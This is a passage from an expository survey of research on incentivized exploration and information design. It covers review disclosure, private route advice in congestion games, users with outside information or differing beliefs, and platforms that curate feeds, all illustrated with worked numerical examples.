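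### Showing reviews instead of giving advice

All of these policies depend on users trusting a recommendation alone. Slivkins lists reasons why real people may not, including reluctance to follow advice without evidence and dislike of being singled out for experiments. In *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* (2018, revised March 2026), Immorlica, Mao and colleagues have the platform show each user a set of past reviews instead of a recommendation.

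Before any reviews arrive, the platform decides whose reviews each user will see, so it can't pick only the favorable ones. If a user sees someone's review, she also sees everything that person saw. She can therefore take the reviews at face value, without working out why earlier users chose as they did. Her estimate of an option only has to stay close to its average review once there are enough reviews, so she doesn't have to be a perfect Bayesian and may be optimistic or pessimistic within that margin.

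Suppose a meal is good 60% of the time at Anna's restaurant and 65% of the time at Ben's. Diners go by the average review, assume 50% for a place without reviews, and choose Anna's in a tie. If every diner sees all earlier reviews, Anna's average has a one in three chance of never falling below 50%, in which case nobody ever tries Ben's.

Now the platform puts the first 20,000 diners into 10,000 pairs. The first diner in each pair sees no reviews and goes to Anna's. The second sees only the first diner's review and goes to Ben's if it was bad. This happens by chance in about 4,000 pairs, so some diners try Ben's without hidden recommendations. Everyone after them sees all the reviews, about 16,000 for Anna's averaging 60% and 4,000 for Ben's averaging 65%, and goes to Ben's. Immorlica and colleagues call such small groups "focus groups."

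With focus groups followed by full disclosure, regret grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$. The weakness of this design is that it uses the same number of testers whether the restaurants are very different or nearly the same. Immorlica and colleagues improve on it by adding a middle layer of users, each of whom sees the reviews from one batch of focus groups. If one restaurant is much better, every batch shows it, and the whole middle layer goes there. If the two are close, the batches disagree by chance, so the middle layer tries both and produces more data when they are needed. For two options, this lowers regret to about $T^{4/7}$, or from 10,000 to 2,700 for a million users, ignoring constants and logarithms. More layers lower it to about $\sqrt{T}$, the best possible rate, while every user still sees a substantial share of the earlier reviews.

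The focus groups have to stay separate. If everyone can see what a few early users chose, perhaps because they are celebrities who post about it elsewhere, there is a real chance that these users settle on the worse option and everybody else follows them. Delayed reviews can cause a similar problem within a group. If many of its first members choose before any reviews appear, they may all pick the same restaurant, and their reviews may leave so little doubt about its quality that nobody in the group tries the other one.

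## What changes when users get in each other's way?

In most of the examples so far, one driver's trip did not slow anyone else down, but on a busy road it does. If an app tells everyone to take the quick road, that road stops being quick, so the app has to send drivers on different routes.

### Sending half the drivers

Suppose many drivers set out at once, each too small a part of the traffic to affect it alone. The safe road costs each driver 1, however many use it. The second road costs $x$ in the good state and $x+2$ in the bad state, where $x$ is the share of drivers on it. The two states are equally likely.

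If the app publishes the state, everyone takes the second road on good days, because its cost reaches 1, the cost of the safe road, only once every driver has joined. On bad days the second road costs at least 2, so nobody takes it. Without any information, it costs $x+1$ on average, so everyone stays on the safe road. Each driver's cost is 1 in every case.

A planner who could give orders would do better. On a good day, the average cost per driver is

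$$x\cdot x+(1-x)\cdot 1$$

which is lowest at $x=0.5$, where it equals 0.75. On a bad day the planner keeps everyone on the safe road, at a cost of 1. The first best therefore costs 0.875 on average.

The app can achieve this with advice alone. On good days it privately tells a random half of the drivers to take the second road and the other half to take the safe road. On bad days it tells everyone to take the safe road. Two obedience constraints must hold for drivers to follow this advice.

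A driver who is told to take the second road knows that the state is good. Her cost is 0.5 on the second road and 1 on the safe road, so she follows the recommendation.

A driver who hears "safe road" can't be sure. She hears it on all bad days and on half of the good ones, so her posterior for "good" is $0.25/(0.25+0.5)=1/3$. If she took the second road anyway, she would pay 0.5 on a good day and 2 on a bad one:

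$$\tfrac13\times 0.5+\tfrac23\times 2=1.5$$

This is more than 1, so she obeys too.

| What drivers learn | Share on the second road, good day | Share on the second road, bad day | Average cost, good day | Average cost, bad day | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The state | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only a private recommendation | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.875 |

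### Why the advice has to stay private

If the app also published the state, then on good days the drivers it had told to take the safe road would see that the second road costs only 0.5. They would switch until it cost 1, and the whole gain would disappear.

A vaguer public message doesn't help either. Suppose it leaves everyone with the same probability $p$ that the state is bad. The second road then has an average cost of $x+2p$. If $2p$ is less than 1, drivers take it until its average cost reaches 1, and if $2p$ is more than 1, nobody takes it. Every driver's average cost is therefore 1, whatever the message was.

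In their 2017 conference paper *Reducing Congestion Through Information Design*, Das, Kamenica and Mirka found the same pattern in an example where the uncertain road's cost doesn't depend on traffic. A highway costs 0 when clear and 1 during construction, and the two conditions are equally likely. A back road costs $1/3+2s$, where $s$ is the share of drivers on it. The average cost is 1/2 whether drivers get full, partial or no public information.

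The first best in this example has an expected cost of 17/36, or about 0.472, and private advice achieves it. When there is construction, the app sends a random sixth of the drivers to the back road, and otherwise it sends everyone to the highway. A driver told to take the highway expects a cost of 5/11 (about 0.455) on the highway and 0.485 on the back road. A driver told to take the back road expects a cost of 2/3 on the back road and 1 on the highway.

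With linear delays like these, the possible gain is limited. Das and colleagues cite a theorem by Roughgarden and Tardos that the average delay of selfish drivers who know the state is at most a third above the optimum. The first example reaches this limit on good days, when the average delay is 1 for drivers who know the state and 0.75 under the planner.

Private recommendations can reveal the state if drivers compare them. If two drivers in the first example find that theirs differ, both know that the state is good, and the one sent to the safe road will change her mind. A second phone has a similar effect if the app makes a separate random draw for it. If every driver had two phones, three quarters of them would be told "second road" at least once on a good day, and the average cost would rise from 0.875 to about 0.906. Das and colleagues think this problem is small, because most travel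 on American roads is by people driving alone and GPS is precise enough for an app to give the same advice to every phone in a vehicle.

A rival app that revealed the state could do more damage. A single driver who switched to it would average 0.75, with 0.5 on good days and 1 on bad days. She would gain, but if everyone switched, the average would return to 1. Das and colleagues suggest that a few stable firms dealing with each other repeatedly might avoid this, helped by large apps' advantage in collecting data.

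The random draw also decides who gets the better road. Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and Como (2025), in *On Optimality of Private Information in Bayesian Routing Games*, call a policy fair if, in every state, any two people making the same trip have the same chance of receiving each message. They also give a way to do this without making the amount of traffic on each road random. The app arranges the drivers around an imaginary circle, picks a random starting point, and sends the half-circle after it to the second road, so exactly half the drivers go every time and each driver is equally likely to be sent.

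### How much uncertainty the platform needs

In the first example, drivers follow the advice to take the safe road because the second road might be very bad. If the penalty in the bad state is $d$ instead of 2, the constraint is

$$\tfrac13\times 0.5+\tfrac23\,d\;\ge\;1,\qquad\text{or}\qquad d\ge 1.25$$

With a smaller penalty, the drivers sent to the safe road would rather risk the second road. At $d=1.1$, their expected cost there would be only 0.9.

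The app can then still do better than publishing the state. At $d=1.1$, its best policy sends about 61% of drivers to the second road on good days and about 6% on bad ones, for an average cost of 0.886. Sending some drivers there on bad days helps keep the others on the safe road, because it makes the second road more crowded on the days that worry them.

Cianfanelli, Ambrogio and Como (2023), in *Information design in Bayesian routing games*, give a general condition for two roads whose travel times rise linearly with traffic. Suppose that each road takes 1 longer with all the traffic than with none, and that one of them is slower by an uncertain amount when both are empty. This amount has mean $m$ between 0 and 2 and variance $\sigma^2$. As long as the planner would use both roads in every state, private advice achieves the first best if and only if

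$$\sigma^2\;\ge\;m\,(2-m)$$

If one road is slower by 0.2 on average, the difference has to vary by about 0.6 in either direction for the app to achieve the first best. If drivers know the difference exactly, the variance is 0, so the app can achieve the first best only if $m$ is 0 or 2, and in those cases selfish drivers choose it without advice. Cianfanelli and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about the roads is good for the system when an informed planner advises drivers.

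Ambrogio and colleagues extend the analysis from parallel roads to networks where the traffic on each stretch of road reveals how many drivers took each route. Their exact conditions are hard to interpret, so they also give simpler ones that guarantee the first best. These simpler conditions become more restrictive as the networks become more general.

Finding the best policy is harder than it was for a single driver. Let $\pi_i(s)$ be the share of drivers whom the app sends to route $i$ in state $s$, and $c_i$ the cost of that route. The obedience constraint against another route $j$ is

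$$\sum_s \mu(s)\,\pi_i(s)\,\bigl[c_i(\pi(s),s)-c_j(\pi(s),s)\bigr]\;\le\;0$$

The shares now affect both the probability of hearing the advice and the travel times, so the problem is no longer a linear program. Cianfanelli and colleagues show that it remains easy to solve for two parallel roads with linear delays, but in general it may have many local optima. The constraint for a Bayes correlated equilibrium stays linear because it assigns a probability to every complete list of recommendations, one for each driver. With 20 drivers and two roads, there are more than a million such lists.

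### A shortcut that slows everyone down

Private advice doesn't always achieve the first best. The second example of Das and colleagues is a version of Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's trip longer. Two routes lead from the start to the destination. Each has one stretch that always takes time 1 and one that takes $\omega$ times the share of drivers on it, where $\omega$ is equally likely to be 1 or 1.75. The two stretches come in opposite order on the two routes. A bridge that takes no time to cross joins the midpoints, so a driver can use both of the stretches that slow with traffic and avoid both fixed ones.

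A planner would never use the bridge and would send half the drivers along each outer route, for an average cost of 1.6875. Drivers who know the state use the bridge until it no longer saves time, and have a cost of 2 in either state. Any other public message also leads to an average cost of 2.

The best private policy sends 34% of drivers to the outer routes when $\omega$ is 1, and 77% when it is 1.75. This brings the average down to 1.905, about 30% of the way to the first best.

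Some people here do worse than under full disclosure, which never happens in the highway example. By the paper's figures, when $\omega$ is 1.75, drivers face a cost of about 2.08 on the outer routes and 2.15 over the bridge, compared with 2 if they had known the state. They make up for this when $\omega$ is 1, where nobody's cost exceeds 1.83.

### When a jam outlasts the driver who caused it

In the examples above, the platform knew the state and everyone left at once. *When Congestion Games Meet Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Li and Duan, 2022) adds congestion to the earlier model, in which drivers set out one after another and hiding all the data worked.

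Each road now carries a delay $\ell$ that passes from one driver to the next. A fraction $a$ of it remains when the next driver arrives, and a driver who takes the road adds $\Delta$:

$$\ell_{\text{next}}=\begin{cases}a\,\ell+\Delta & \text{if the driver took this road}\\ a\,\ell & \text{if she did not}\end{cases}$$

On the safe road, $a$ is fixed and below 1. On a risky road, $a$ switches at random between a low value, where jams clear quickly, and a value of at least 1, where they never clear by themselves. Drivers' hazard reports help the platform estimate which value currently applies.

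Without congestion, selfish drivers always tried the risky road too little. With congestion, they can also use it too much. Suppose half the delay on the risky road clears between one driver and the next, and each driver adds 1 minute. If everyone takes this road, its delay settles at 2 minutes. The safe road has a delay of just over 2 minutes that hardly ever clears, so selfish drivers never choose it. If one driver took it anyway, her trip would take barely longer, and the next drivers on the risky road would wait 1 minute, then 1.5, then 1.75, and so on, saving 2 minutes in total.

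Li and Duan prove that drivers use the risky road too much when its probability of being in bad condition is below a threshold, and too little when the probability is above it. They overuse the road because they ignore the delay they cause later drivers, and underuse it because they ignore the value of their reports. The threshold is 0.45 in one of the paper's simulations.

Publishing the data is at least as bad as it was without congestion, with a price of anarchy of $1/(1-\beta)$ or more.

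Hiding the data is even worse when drivers delay each other. Suppose the safe road has no delay now but clears very slowly, while the risky road has a leftover delay of 1,000 minutes that will be gone before the next driver arrives. Each driver adds 1 minute of delay to the road she takes. A driver who can't see the delays knows only that the risky road clears faster, so she takes it and waits 1,000 minutes. Everyone after her takes it too and waits 1 minute. A planner would send the first driver down the safe road, where she would not wait, and the others down the risky road once it had cleared. With $\beta=0.9$, the total discounted wait is 1,009 minutes for the selfish drivers and 8.1 for the planner, a ratio of about 125. The ratio grows without limit as the leftover delay grows, so the price of anarchy is infinite.

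Without congestion, hiding information worked for two reasons that no longer hold. First, advice to take the safe road was always in the driver's own interest. With congestion, the planner sometimes sends her there to keep the other road clear for later drivers, as in the example with half the drivers, and she may refuse if she thinks this is likely. Second, costs had an upper limit and the road changed regardless of what drivers did, so a driver who knew only the long-run averages could sensibly estimate her cost. The delay on a crowded road depends on what earlier drivers did and can be any size.

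The infinite ratio also depends on how drivers interpret advice. Li and Duan assume that a driver who can't see the delays keeps to the risky road even when the app recommends the safe one. A sophisticated driver would treat that recommendation as evidence that the risky road is jammed, because the planner is more likely to give it then. The proof therefore doesn't show that recommendations alone must fail with sophisticated drivers.

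### Showing the delays only when it helps

Li and Duan propose a middle course, *selective information disclosure*. The platform always gives the socially optimal recommendation and never shows the probability of a hazard, earlier reports or the routes that earlier drivers took. It shows the current delays only if the driver would otherwise choose a risky road when the planner wants her on the safe one. The driver facing the 1,000-minute jam sees it and takes the safe road. If a driver without information would choose the safe road, the platform hides the delays to avoid discouraging her from exploring.

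This keeps the price of anarchy at or below

$$\frac{1}{1-\beta/2}$$

which is never more than 2. For $\beta=0.99$ it is about 1.98, compared with at least 100 for publishing everything. The remaining loss comes from drivers who see the delays, find that the risky road is still slightly quicker and keep crowding it, as in the example with the 2-minute delay. A planner who sent the first driver the other way could at most halve the delay for each driver after her, which gives the bound.

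The guarantee relies on drivers accepting a recommendation of the risky road when they can't see the delays and would otherwise have taken the safe one. Li and Duan therefore assume that drivers trust this advice, although their proof against hiding assumes that drivers ignore advice to take the safe road. The difference makes some sense, because a recommendation of the risky road is usually good news about that road, while a recommendation of the safe road may only mean that the planner wants to keep drivers off the risky one. But a full account would derive both responses from the same obedience constraints.

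In simulations with two risky roads, the cost when selfish drivers saw all the data was on average more than 10 times the optimum, and selective disclosure reduced it to less than twice the optimum. The losses from selfish driving shrank as the number of risky roads increased.

In their 2025 extension, Li and Duan let drivers arrive at random, with probability $\lambda$ at each step. The average gap between drivers is then $1/\lambda$ steps, so $\beta^{1/\lambda}$ replaces $\beta$ in the formulas. If $\beta=0.99$ and a driver arrives at every second step on average, publishing the data has a price of anarchy of at least 50 instead of 100. Selective disclosure keeps it below 2, including on chains of several road sections and when the probabilities that a road changes condition vary over time. In a test on real traffic data from a more complicated network, the method's average cost was close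 to the optimum.

### When the platform knows nothing extra

Private advice can be useful even if the platform has no information of its own. Sun and Nayyar (2026), in *Action Recommendations for Sequentially Rational Strategic Agents*, study a designer and two users who all see the current state and the full history. Each user knows everything except what the designer has just recommended to the other. This is the setting of Aumann's correlated equilibrium, repeated over several steps as the state changes.

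In one example, two senders share a channel that can carry 3 packets at a time. If they send more than 3 in total, nothing gets through and each loses 0.1. Otherwise, each earns 1 for every packet it sends. The designer also wants the channel to be full, but cares more about equal shares for the senders.

Suppose that each sender has 2 packets waiting and that this is the last step. The designer would like each to send 1. If it recommended this every time, each sender would know that the other was sending 1, and would send 2. So the designer sometimes recommends that one of them send 2 and the other 1. A sender who hears "1" then has to worry that the other has heard "2". If she sends 2 anyway, she gains 1 if the other sends 1, and loses 1.1 if the other sends 2. Let $p$ be the probability that the designer recommends 1 to both, and split the rest evenly between the two unequal pairs. She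 obeys if

$$p\times 1\;\le\;\frac{1-p}{2}\times 1.1$$

The designer can therefore recommend the equal split only a little over 35% of the time. Sun and Nayyar find that their policy uses the unequal pairs 64% of the time at the last of ten steps but only 2% of the time at the first, when a sender who holds back a packet can still send it later.

They find the policy for all ten steps by working backwards. At the last step, they solve one linear program for each state. The unknowns are the probabilities of each pair of recommendations, which must satisfy both senders' obedience constraints. The solution also gives each sender's expected earnings from that state, $W_T$.

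They then move back one step. A sender's payoff from an action is now its immediate reward $r$ plus the average of $W_T$ over the states it may lead to, written $\overline{W}$. For a sender in state $z$ who hears $m$ and considers $u$ instead, the constraint is

$$\sum_{m'}\pi_t(m,m'\mid z)\,\Bigl[r(z,m,m')+\overline{W}_{t+1}(z,m,m')-r(z,u,m')-\overline{W}_{t+1}(z,u,m')\Bigr]\;\ge\;0$$

where $m'$ is the recommendation to the other sender. The later values are already known numbers, so the constraint is linear in the probabilities. If they had tried to solve for all the steps at once, the constraints would have contained products of unknowns. Each sender in the example can hold from 0 to 3 packets, which makes 16 states, so ten steps take 160 small linear programs. Because each program includes the constraints for its own state and step, obeying is the best choice at every point, whatever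 happened before.

A designer who could give orders would earn 44.83 over the ten steps. With recommendations it earns 43.33, about 3% less, and each sender earns 8.67 instead of 8.01. If the designer could give orders but had to guarantee each sender the same 8.67 in total, it would earn 43.55. It earns 0.22 less than that with recommendations because following them must be worthwhile for senders at every step, not only on average.

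When a channel can carry only 1 packet, the advice can look perverse. In one case, the designer would like neither sender to transmit, but each would gain by sending a packet if the other stayed silent. The policy instead tells both to send one, which jams the channel.

Sun and Nayyar state that working backwards finds the best of all obedient policies, including those that depend on the past. That claim is too strong if the designer can commit to its policy in advance. Suppose there are two steps, and at the second there are two stable ways to coordinate, one good for both users and one bad for both. The designer could promise to recommend the good one if both users obeyed at the first step, and the bad one otherwise. Each user would follow either recommendation at the second step as long as she expected the other to. The threat of the bad one could therefore persuade both to accept advice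 at the first step that they would otherwise refuse. The backward method misses this policy because at the second step it always picks what the designer then likes best. It gives the right answer for a designer who can't commit to threats that it would later rather not carry out.

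## What if users have other information or other beliefs?

Most of the examples so far have assumed that the platform knows everything its users know, that everyone starts from the same prior, and that users can work out what each recommendation implies. The first assumption fails when users have *external information*, which is anything they learn from sources other than the platform, such as a traffic report on the radio. External information matters most when the platform needs someone to explore, because users will explore an option only if they don't know how bad it looks.

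### When the platform can't tell who knows what

The Swan and the Crown now have different rewards. The Swan's reward is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the Crown's is 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. One stay still permanently reveals a hotel's reward. Guest 1 chooses the Swan because its expected reward is 0.5, compared with 0.4 for the Crown.

If guests learn only what the platform tells them, the standard exploration scheme needs two more guests. The platform sends guest 2 to the Crown if the Swan's reward was below about 0.8, and guest 3 gains about 0.18 on average by following a recommendation to go to the Crown.

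Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro use these rewards in *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* to show the effect of external information. Suppose each guest has a 50% chance of having seen the whole record of earlier stays. A platform that knows which guests have seen it can still explore with the others.

Now suppose the platform can't tell which guests have seen the record. A guest who has seen that the Swan's reward was 0.7 will refuse the Crown. If the platform may give only advice that every possible guest would follow, it can never recommend an untried Crown once the Swan's reward has come out above 0.4. The Swan's reward is that high 60% of the time, and in two fifths of those cases the Crown is the better hotel. Later guests get 0.628 on average, the same as under full disclosure, compared with 0.7 if the platform had learned both rewards.

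### Users who pick any reasonable option

Chakarov and colleagues respond by dropping the requirement that every user follow the recommendation. They call an action *dominated* if some other action is at least as good in every scenario that fits what the user knows, and better in at least one. They assume only that users avoid dominated actions. The platform may send any message it likes, and it succeeds if exploration happens no matter which undominated actions users pick.

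By this standard, the platform can explore in the hotel example. It recommends the Crown as in the original scheme. Guests who have seen the record may refuse, so it repeats the recommendation until someone goes, which takes two attempts on average. Guests who haven't seen the record still have reason to go, though less than before. Guest 3 might now be testing the Crown herself because guest 2 refused, so her average gain from following the recommendation falls from 0.18 to about 0.03.

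The policy uses ordinary recommendations and fails the old test only because some guests turn them down, so the example is better evidence of a weakness in the test than of a limit on advice. Advice does become less effective as the share of informed guests grows. If 99 guests in 100 have seen the record, the platform needs about 100 attempts on average to find one who hasn't. If all of them have, no message can get anyone to the Crown after a good stay at the Swan.

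The assumption that users avoid dominated choices also covers cases where a user has no probabilities to work with. Suppose the Swan pays exactly 0.5 and the Crown pays anything from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.5. Guest 1 might choose either, and guest 2 has no basis for putting a probability on that choice. If guest 1 stayed at the Crown, the platform sends guest 2 the Crown's reward. If guest 1 stayed at the Swan, it sends a random number between 0.5 and 1. When guest 2 sees 0.8, either the Crown pays 0.8 or the number is random and the Crown still averages 0.5. Choosing the Crown can't lower her average reward and may raise it, so the Swan is dominated. After her stay, the platform knows both rewards.

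The drawback of assuming so little is that users may be very stubborn. Suppose guests consider two theories possible: either the Swan is worth 0 and the Crown 0.5, or the reverse. A third hotel, the Bell, is worth 0.25 or 0.55 with equal probability under both theories. Guests who accept any undominated advice will try the Bell first and, if it turns out to be worth 0.25, let the platform send one of them to the Swan to find out which theory is right. But guests who choose for themselves may all stay at the Bell forever, because neither of the other hotels beats it under both theories. Half the time they then get 0.25 when a better hotel is available, and the platform can't help because it never learns which hotel is better.

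A little inertia can have the same effect. Suppose guests won't switch hotels for an expected gain below 0.1. One hotel is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the other is worth 0.45 or 0.525. Even if the first hotel is worth 1, guests may settle on the second and never find out.

These are worst cases. A guest at the Bell who leaned even slightly towards one theory would want to leave once she knew that the Bell was worth 0.25.

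### Users who can see each other

A user can spoil the scheme without seeing any rewards. In the first version of the hotel example, suppose guest 3 saw guest 2 walk into the Swan. She knows that the platform would have sent guest 2 to the Crown if the Swan's reward had been below about 0.8. So she expects a reward of about 0.9 from the Swan, and she refuses the Crown.

How much of this can a platform tolerate? Bahar, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2015), in *Economic Recommendation Systems*, draw a network in which a link between two users means that each can see what the other chose. Suppose that at most $N^{\beta}$ of the $N$ users have more than $N^{\alpha}$ links. They prove that if

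$$2\alpha+\beta<1$$

there is a recommendation scheme that users will follow and under which the share of users who take the worse option shrinks to zero as $N$ grows.

With a million users and $\alpha = 0.2$, the condition allows fewer than about 4,000 people to see more than 16 others. With $\alpha = 0.3$, it allows fewer than about 250 to see more than 63 others. The theorem concerns very large populations, so these figures only illustrate how one limit tightens as the other loosens. A few celebrities whom everybody watches do not violate the condition, as long as ordinary users see few other people. The one-page abstract of *Economic Recommendation Systems* gives the intuition that the planner has less power the more users can see each other.

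Users learn more from seeing other people's rewards than from seeing only their choices. *Recommendation Systems and Self Motivated Users* (2018) nevertheless constructs a scheme that works when each user sees the previous user's choice and reward. It couldn't work in the hotel example, where a guest who sees the Swan's reward knows everything the platform knows. A scheme of this kind can work only if a single result reveals less than the platform's whole record does.

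### Obedience without a shared prior

Users may also start with different beliefs about the odds. Ramalingam and colleagues handle this with swap regret, which is the obedience constraint averaged over users.

Let $I_t$ be the option that the platform recommends to the user in place $t$, and $u_{t,a}$ the reward that option $a$ would give her. A user doesn't know her place, and she gives probability $D(t)$ to being in place $t$. Swap regret, weighted by her beliefs about her place, is

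$$\mathrm{SReg}_D=\max_{\phi}\;\sum_t D(t)\,\bigl[u_{t,\phi(I_t)}-u_{t,I_t}\bigr]$$

where $\phi$ is any rule for replacing recommendations, such as "when told B, take A".

Now consider a user who hears "$a$" and wonders about $b$. Let $\tau$ be her unknown place. Her expected gain from switching is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[u_{\tau,b}-u_{\tau,a}\mid I_\tau=a\bigr]=\frac{\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t:\,I_t=a} D(t)\,(u_{t,b}-u_{t,a})\Bigr]}{\Pr(I_\tau=a)}\;\le\;\frac{R}{\Pr(I_\tau=a)}$$

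Here $R$ is the highest expected swap regret that the platform's algorithm allows. The sum on top is the gain from the rule "when told $a$, take $b$". Swap regret is the gain from the best such rule, so the sum can't exceed $R$ on average. The obedience constraint requires the left side to be zero or less, so the user comes close to satisfying it if $R$ is small.

The argument doesn't require a particular prior, because some learning algorithms keep regret low for every possible sequence of rewards, and therefore on average under any prior. Two users may disagree about which café is better, but each can expect the algorithm to do well given her own beliefs, so the platform doesn't need to know what either of them believes.

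Suppose a service advises 1,000 people and recommends café B to 400 of them, who would have gained 0.01 more on average at café A. The swap regret is $0.4 \times 0.01 = 0.004$ per user. A user who is equally likely to be any of the 1,000 and is told to go to B would gain $0.004/0.4 = 0.01$ on average by going to A, which is hardly worth the trouble. If the service had recommended B to only 10 people, the same swap regret would allow an average gain of 0.4. Low swap regret therefore does not rule out a large gain from ignoring advice that the platform rarely gives.

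To rule this out, Ramalingam and colleagues assume that each user believes every option has at least probability $\alpha$ of beating all the others by $\Delta$ or more. When an option is that good, each failure to recommend it loses at least $\Delta$, so an algorithm with regret $R$ can fail to recommend it at most a fraction $R/\Delta$ of the time. The user therefore expects the algorithm to recommend that option to her with probability at least about $\alpha(1-R/\Delta)$. This bound omits a term for random noise, which shrinks as she becomes less certain of her place.

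The resulting guarantee can be weak in practice. Suppose there are a million users and two options, with rewards between 0 and 1 that don't drift, $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\Delta = 0.1$. If the constant left open in the published bound is 1, a user who has no idea of her place could gain at most about 0.05 by disobeying. But if she can narrow her place down to a window of fewer than about 60,000 people, the bound gives no guarantee. A platform that tunes its algorithm to narrower windows can lower this threshold to about 6,000. Ramalingam and colleagues mention an uncertainty of about 500 places in either direction, but that figure reflects only growth rates, and real numbers would be larger.

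Rewards may change over time, provided that users believe they change slowly. Ramalingam and colleagues also prove that a long sequence of users can be divided into short blocks. If a user would follow the recommendation whichever block she was in, she will also follow it without knowing her block. Rewards therefore need to stay fairly steady only within each block. With a million users, they can drift about a thousand times faster than if they had to stay fairly steady throughout.

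The guarantee again holds only if everyone else follows the advice, and it applies only to the average over all the occasions on which the platform gave a certain piece of advice. A driver who has heard on the radio that the bridge is blocked cares only about the occasions when it was, and the theorem gives no guarantee for those alone.

### Drivers who disagree about the roads

A platform that advises many drivers at once may instead design its policy for a range of beliefs. In *Robust Information Design with Heterogeneous Beliefs in Bayesian Congestion Games*, Hu and Ferguson (2026) start with the prior that the planner thinks users hold and require obedience under every belief within a chosen distance of it. Drivers will then all follow the advice even if their beliefs differ, as long as each belief is within that range.

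The earlier congestion example shows what this costs. The safe road costs 1, and the second road costs $x$ on good days and $x+2$ on bad ones, where $x$ is the share of drivers on it. The app sends a share $x$ of drivers to the second road on good days and nobody on bad days. Drivers who hear "second road" always obey, as before. A driver who thinks that good days have probability $g$ will obey "safe road" if

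$$g(1-x)\,x+(1-g)\times 2\;\ge\;g(1-x)+(1-g),\qquad\text{or}\qquad(1-x)^2\le\frac{1-g}{g}$$

The best policy, $x = 0.5$, therefore still works as long as no driver thinks the probability of a good day is above 0.8. To keep drivers who are more optimistic than that off the second road, the app has to make that road more crowded on good days.

| Most optimistic driver's probability of a good day | Share sent to the second road on good days | Average cost if half of all days are good |
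| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 0.8 | 50% | 0.875 |
| 0.9 | 67% | 0.889 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.912 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.955 |
| Any | 100% | 1 |

Hu and Ferguson prove both patterns in the table for parallel roads with linear delays. The lowest total delay the planner can achieve never falls as the planner allows for a wider range of beliefs. Drivers will follow the advice whatever they believe if the planner recommends, in each state, the routes that fully informed selfish drivers would choose, because each driver's advice is then best for her in every state. But this policy loses all the gains from private advice.

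A planner may not be free to use that policy, for example because some traffic patterns are unacceptable. Hu and Ferguson give an example in which the planner can only send everyone down the first of two roads. In the first state, the first road has cost 0 and the second has cost 2. In the second state, the first road has cost 2 and the second has cost 1. If drivers give the first state a probability of exactly one third, they are indifferent and obey. If their probability is even slightly lower, they all refuse. Any policy that pools states until users are only just willing to obey has this weakness.

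In Hu and Ferguson's simulations with five roads and five states, making the policy robust worsened its performance more as the range of beliefs widened, and the size of this loss varied more between networks. In some networks, no single policy could satisfy every belief in the wider ranges, though this doesn't mean that every driver in them would disobey.

Users may also be unsure of their own prior. Cheng (2025), in *Ambiguous Persuasion with Prior Ambiguity*, assumes that the sender and the user share a set of priors and judge every plan by its worst case. The paper finds that with two states and two actions, the sender gains nothing by being vague about its policy.

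### Learning from refusals

If the platform doesn't know what users believe, it can learn by observing when they refuse its recommendations. *No-regret Bayesian Recommendation to Homogeneous Users* (Feng, Tang and Xu, 2022) studies a video platform that knows how good each video is and wants people to watch. Users all have the same tastes and beliefs, which the platform doesn't know.

The platform can treat unknown tastes and unknown beliefs as one problem. In the obedience constraint, the user's prior probability of a state always multiplies her payoff difference in that state. A driver may refuse the risky road because she thinks jams are common or because she hates them. The platform can't tell which, but it doesn't need to, because only the product of the probability and the payoff difference affects which recommendations she will follow.

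In the two-road example, the platform would have to find the limit on $q$, the probability of recommending the risky road on a jammed morning. Setting $q$ slightly below the limit loses a few trips, but setting it slightly above loses them all. Feng and colleagues compare this with a shop that doesn't know what customers will pay and loses the whole sale if its price is slightly too high, but only pennies if it is slightly too low. They borrow a cautious search from that pricing problem.

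The search raises $q$ in small steps from a level that drivers accept until one of them refuses, then returns to the last level that worked and continues in much smaller steps. If the limit lies somewhere in a gap of width $w$, steps of size $w^2$ are a good choice. There are at most $1/w$ of them, and each loses at most about $w$ trips, so each round loses roughly one trip and ends with one refusal. The gap shrinks from 1/4 to 1/16, then to 1/256 and 1/65,536. Five rounds are enough for a million users, whereas halving the gap each time would take about 20 tests, roughly half of which would end in refusals.

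The platform's total loss from not knowing its users therefore grows only as $\log\log T$ with the number of users $T$. Feng and colleagues prove that no method can make the loss grow more slowly, even with only two states and more kinds of messages than "watch" and "skip". The $\log\log T$ rate holds when the platform knows how users rank the states, such as that a clear road is better than a jammed one. Without the ranking, the platform can still learn, but its loss also grows with the number of states.

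The search is fast because all users are alike, so one refusal reveals the limit for everyone. If users differ, a refusal may mean only that this user is unusually cautious. Each user must also know the current policy, since a driver who doesn't know that $q$ has risen has no reason to start refusing.

### Users who take advice at face value

If a driver takes the recommendation "risky road" to mean that the road is clear, the app in the two-road example can send her there every morning. The planner gets the first best, but the driver's average trip takes 5 minutes longer than before she had the app. The obedience constraints prevent such losses only for drivers who consider how the app chooses its advice.

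A platform can exploit this without saying anything false. *Platform-Induced Coordination* (Chitiva and Hernández, 2026) studies a social network that can't write or alter posts and only chooses whose posts each user sees. Users are of two types, which we can call keen and reluctant, and their posts usually reflect their type. When it sets up the feeds, the platform knows each user's type but not what she will post. Each user then decides how active to be, for example in an election campaign. She wants to suit her own type, respond to the general mood and stay close to what others do.

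These users reason correctly about each other but not about the platform. A user knows how posts relate to types and how many people see each post in her feed, but she doesn't ask why the platform chose these posts for her. Chitiva and Hernández think this fits large platforms, where users see their feeds but not the algorithm that produces them.

Suppose a newcomer reads a feed drawn from four authors, two keen and two reluctant. Keen authors write an enthusiastic post 75% of the time and reluctant ones 25% of the time, and the two types are equally common in the population. The platform shows her only the two keen authors' posts, of which 1.5 are enthusiastic on average. She assumes that each hidden post has an even chance of being enthusiastic, so she adds 1, and her estimate averages 2.5 enthusiastic posts out of four. The true average is 2. A reader who knew the platform's selection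 rule would realise that the hidden authors were reluctant, add 0.5, and be right on average.

Because the newcomer doesn't know the rule, the platform can raise her estimate every day. Chitiva and Hernández prove that it gets the most activity by showing every keen user's posts to everyone and hiding the rest, and the least by doing the opposite. It can aim for any level in between, although with few users it may not reach that level exactly.

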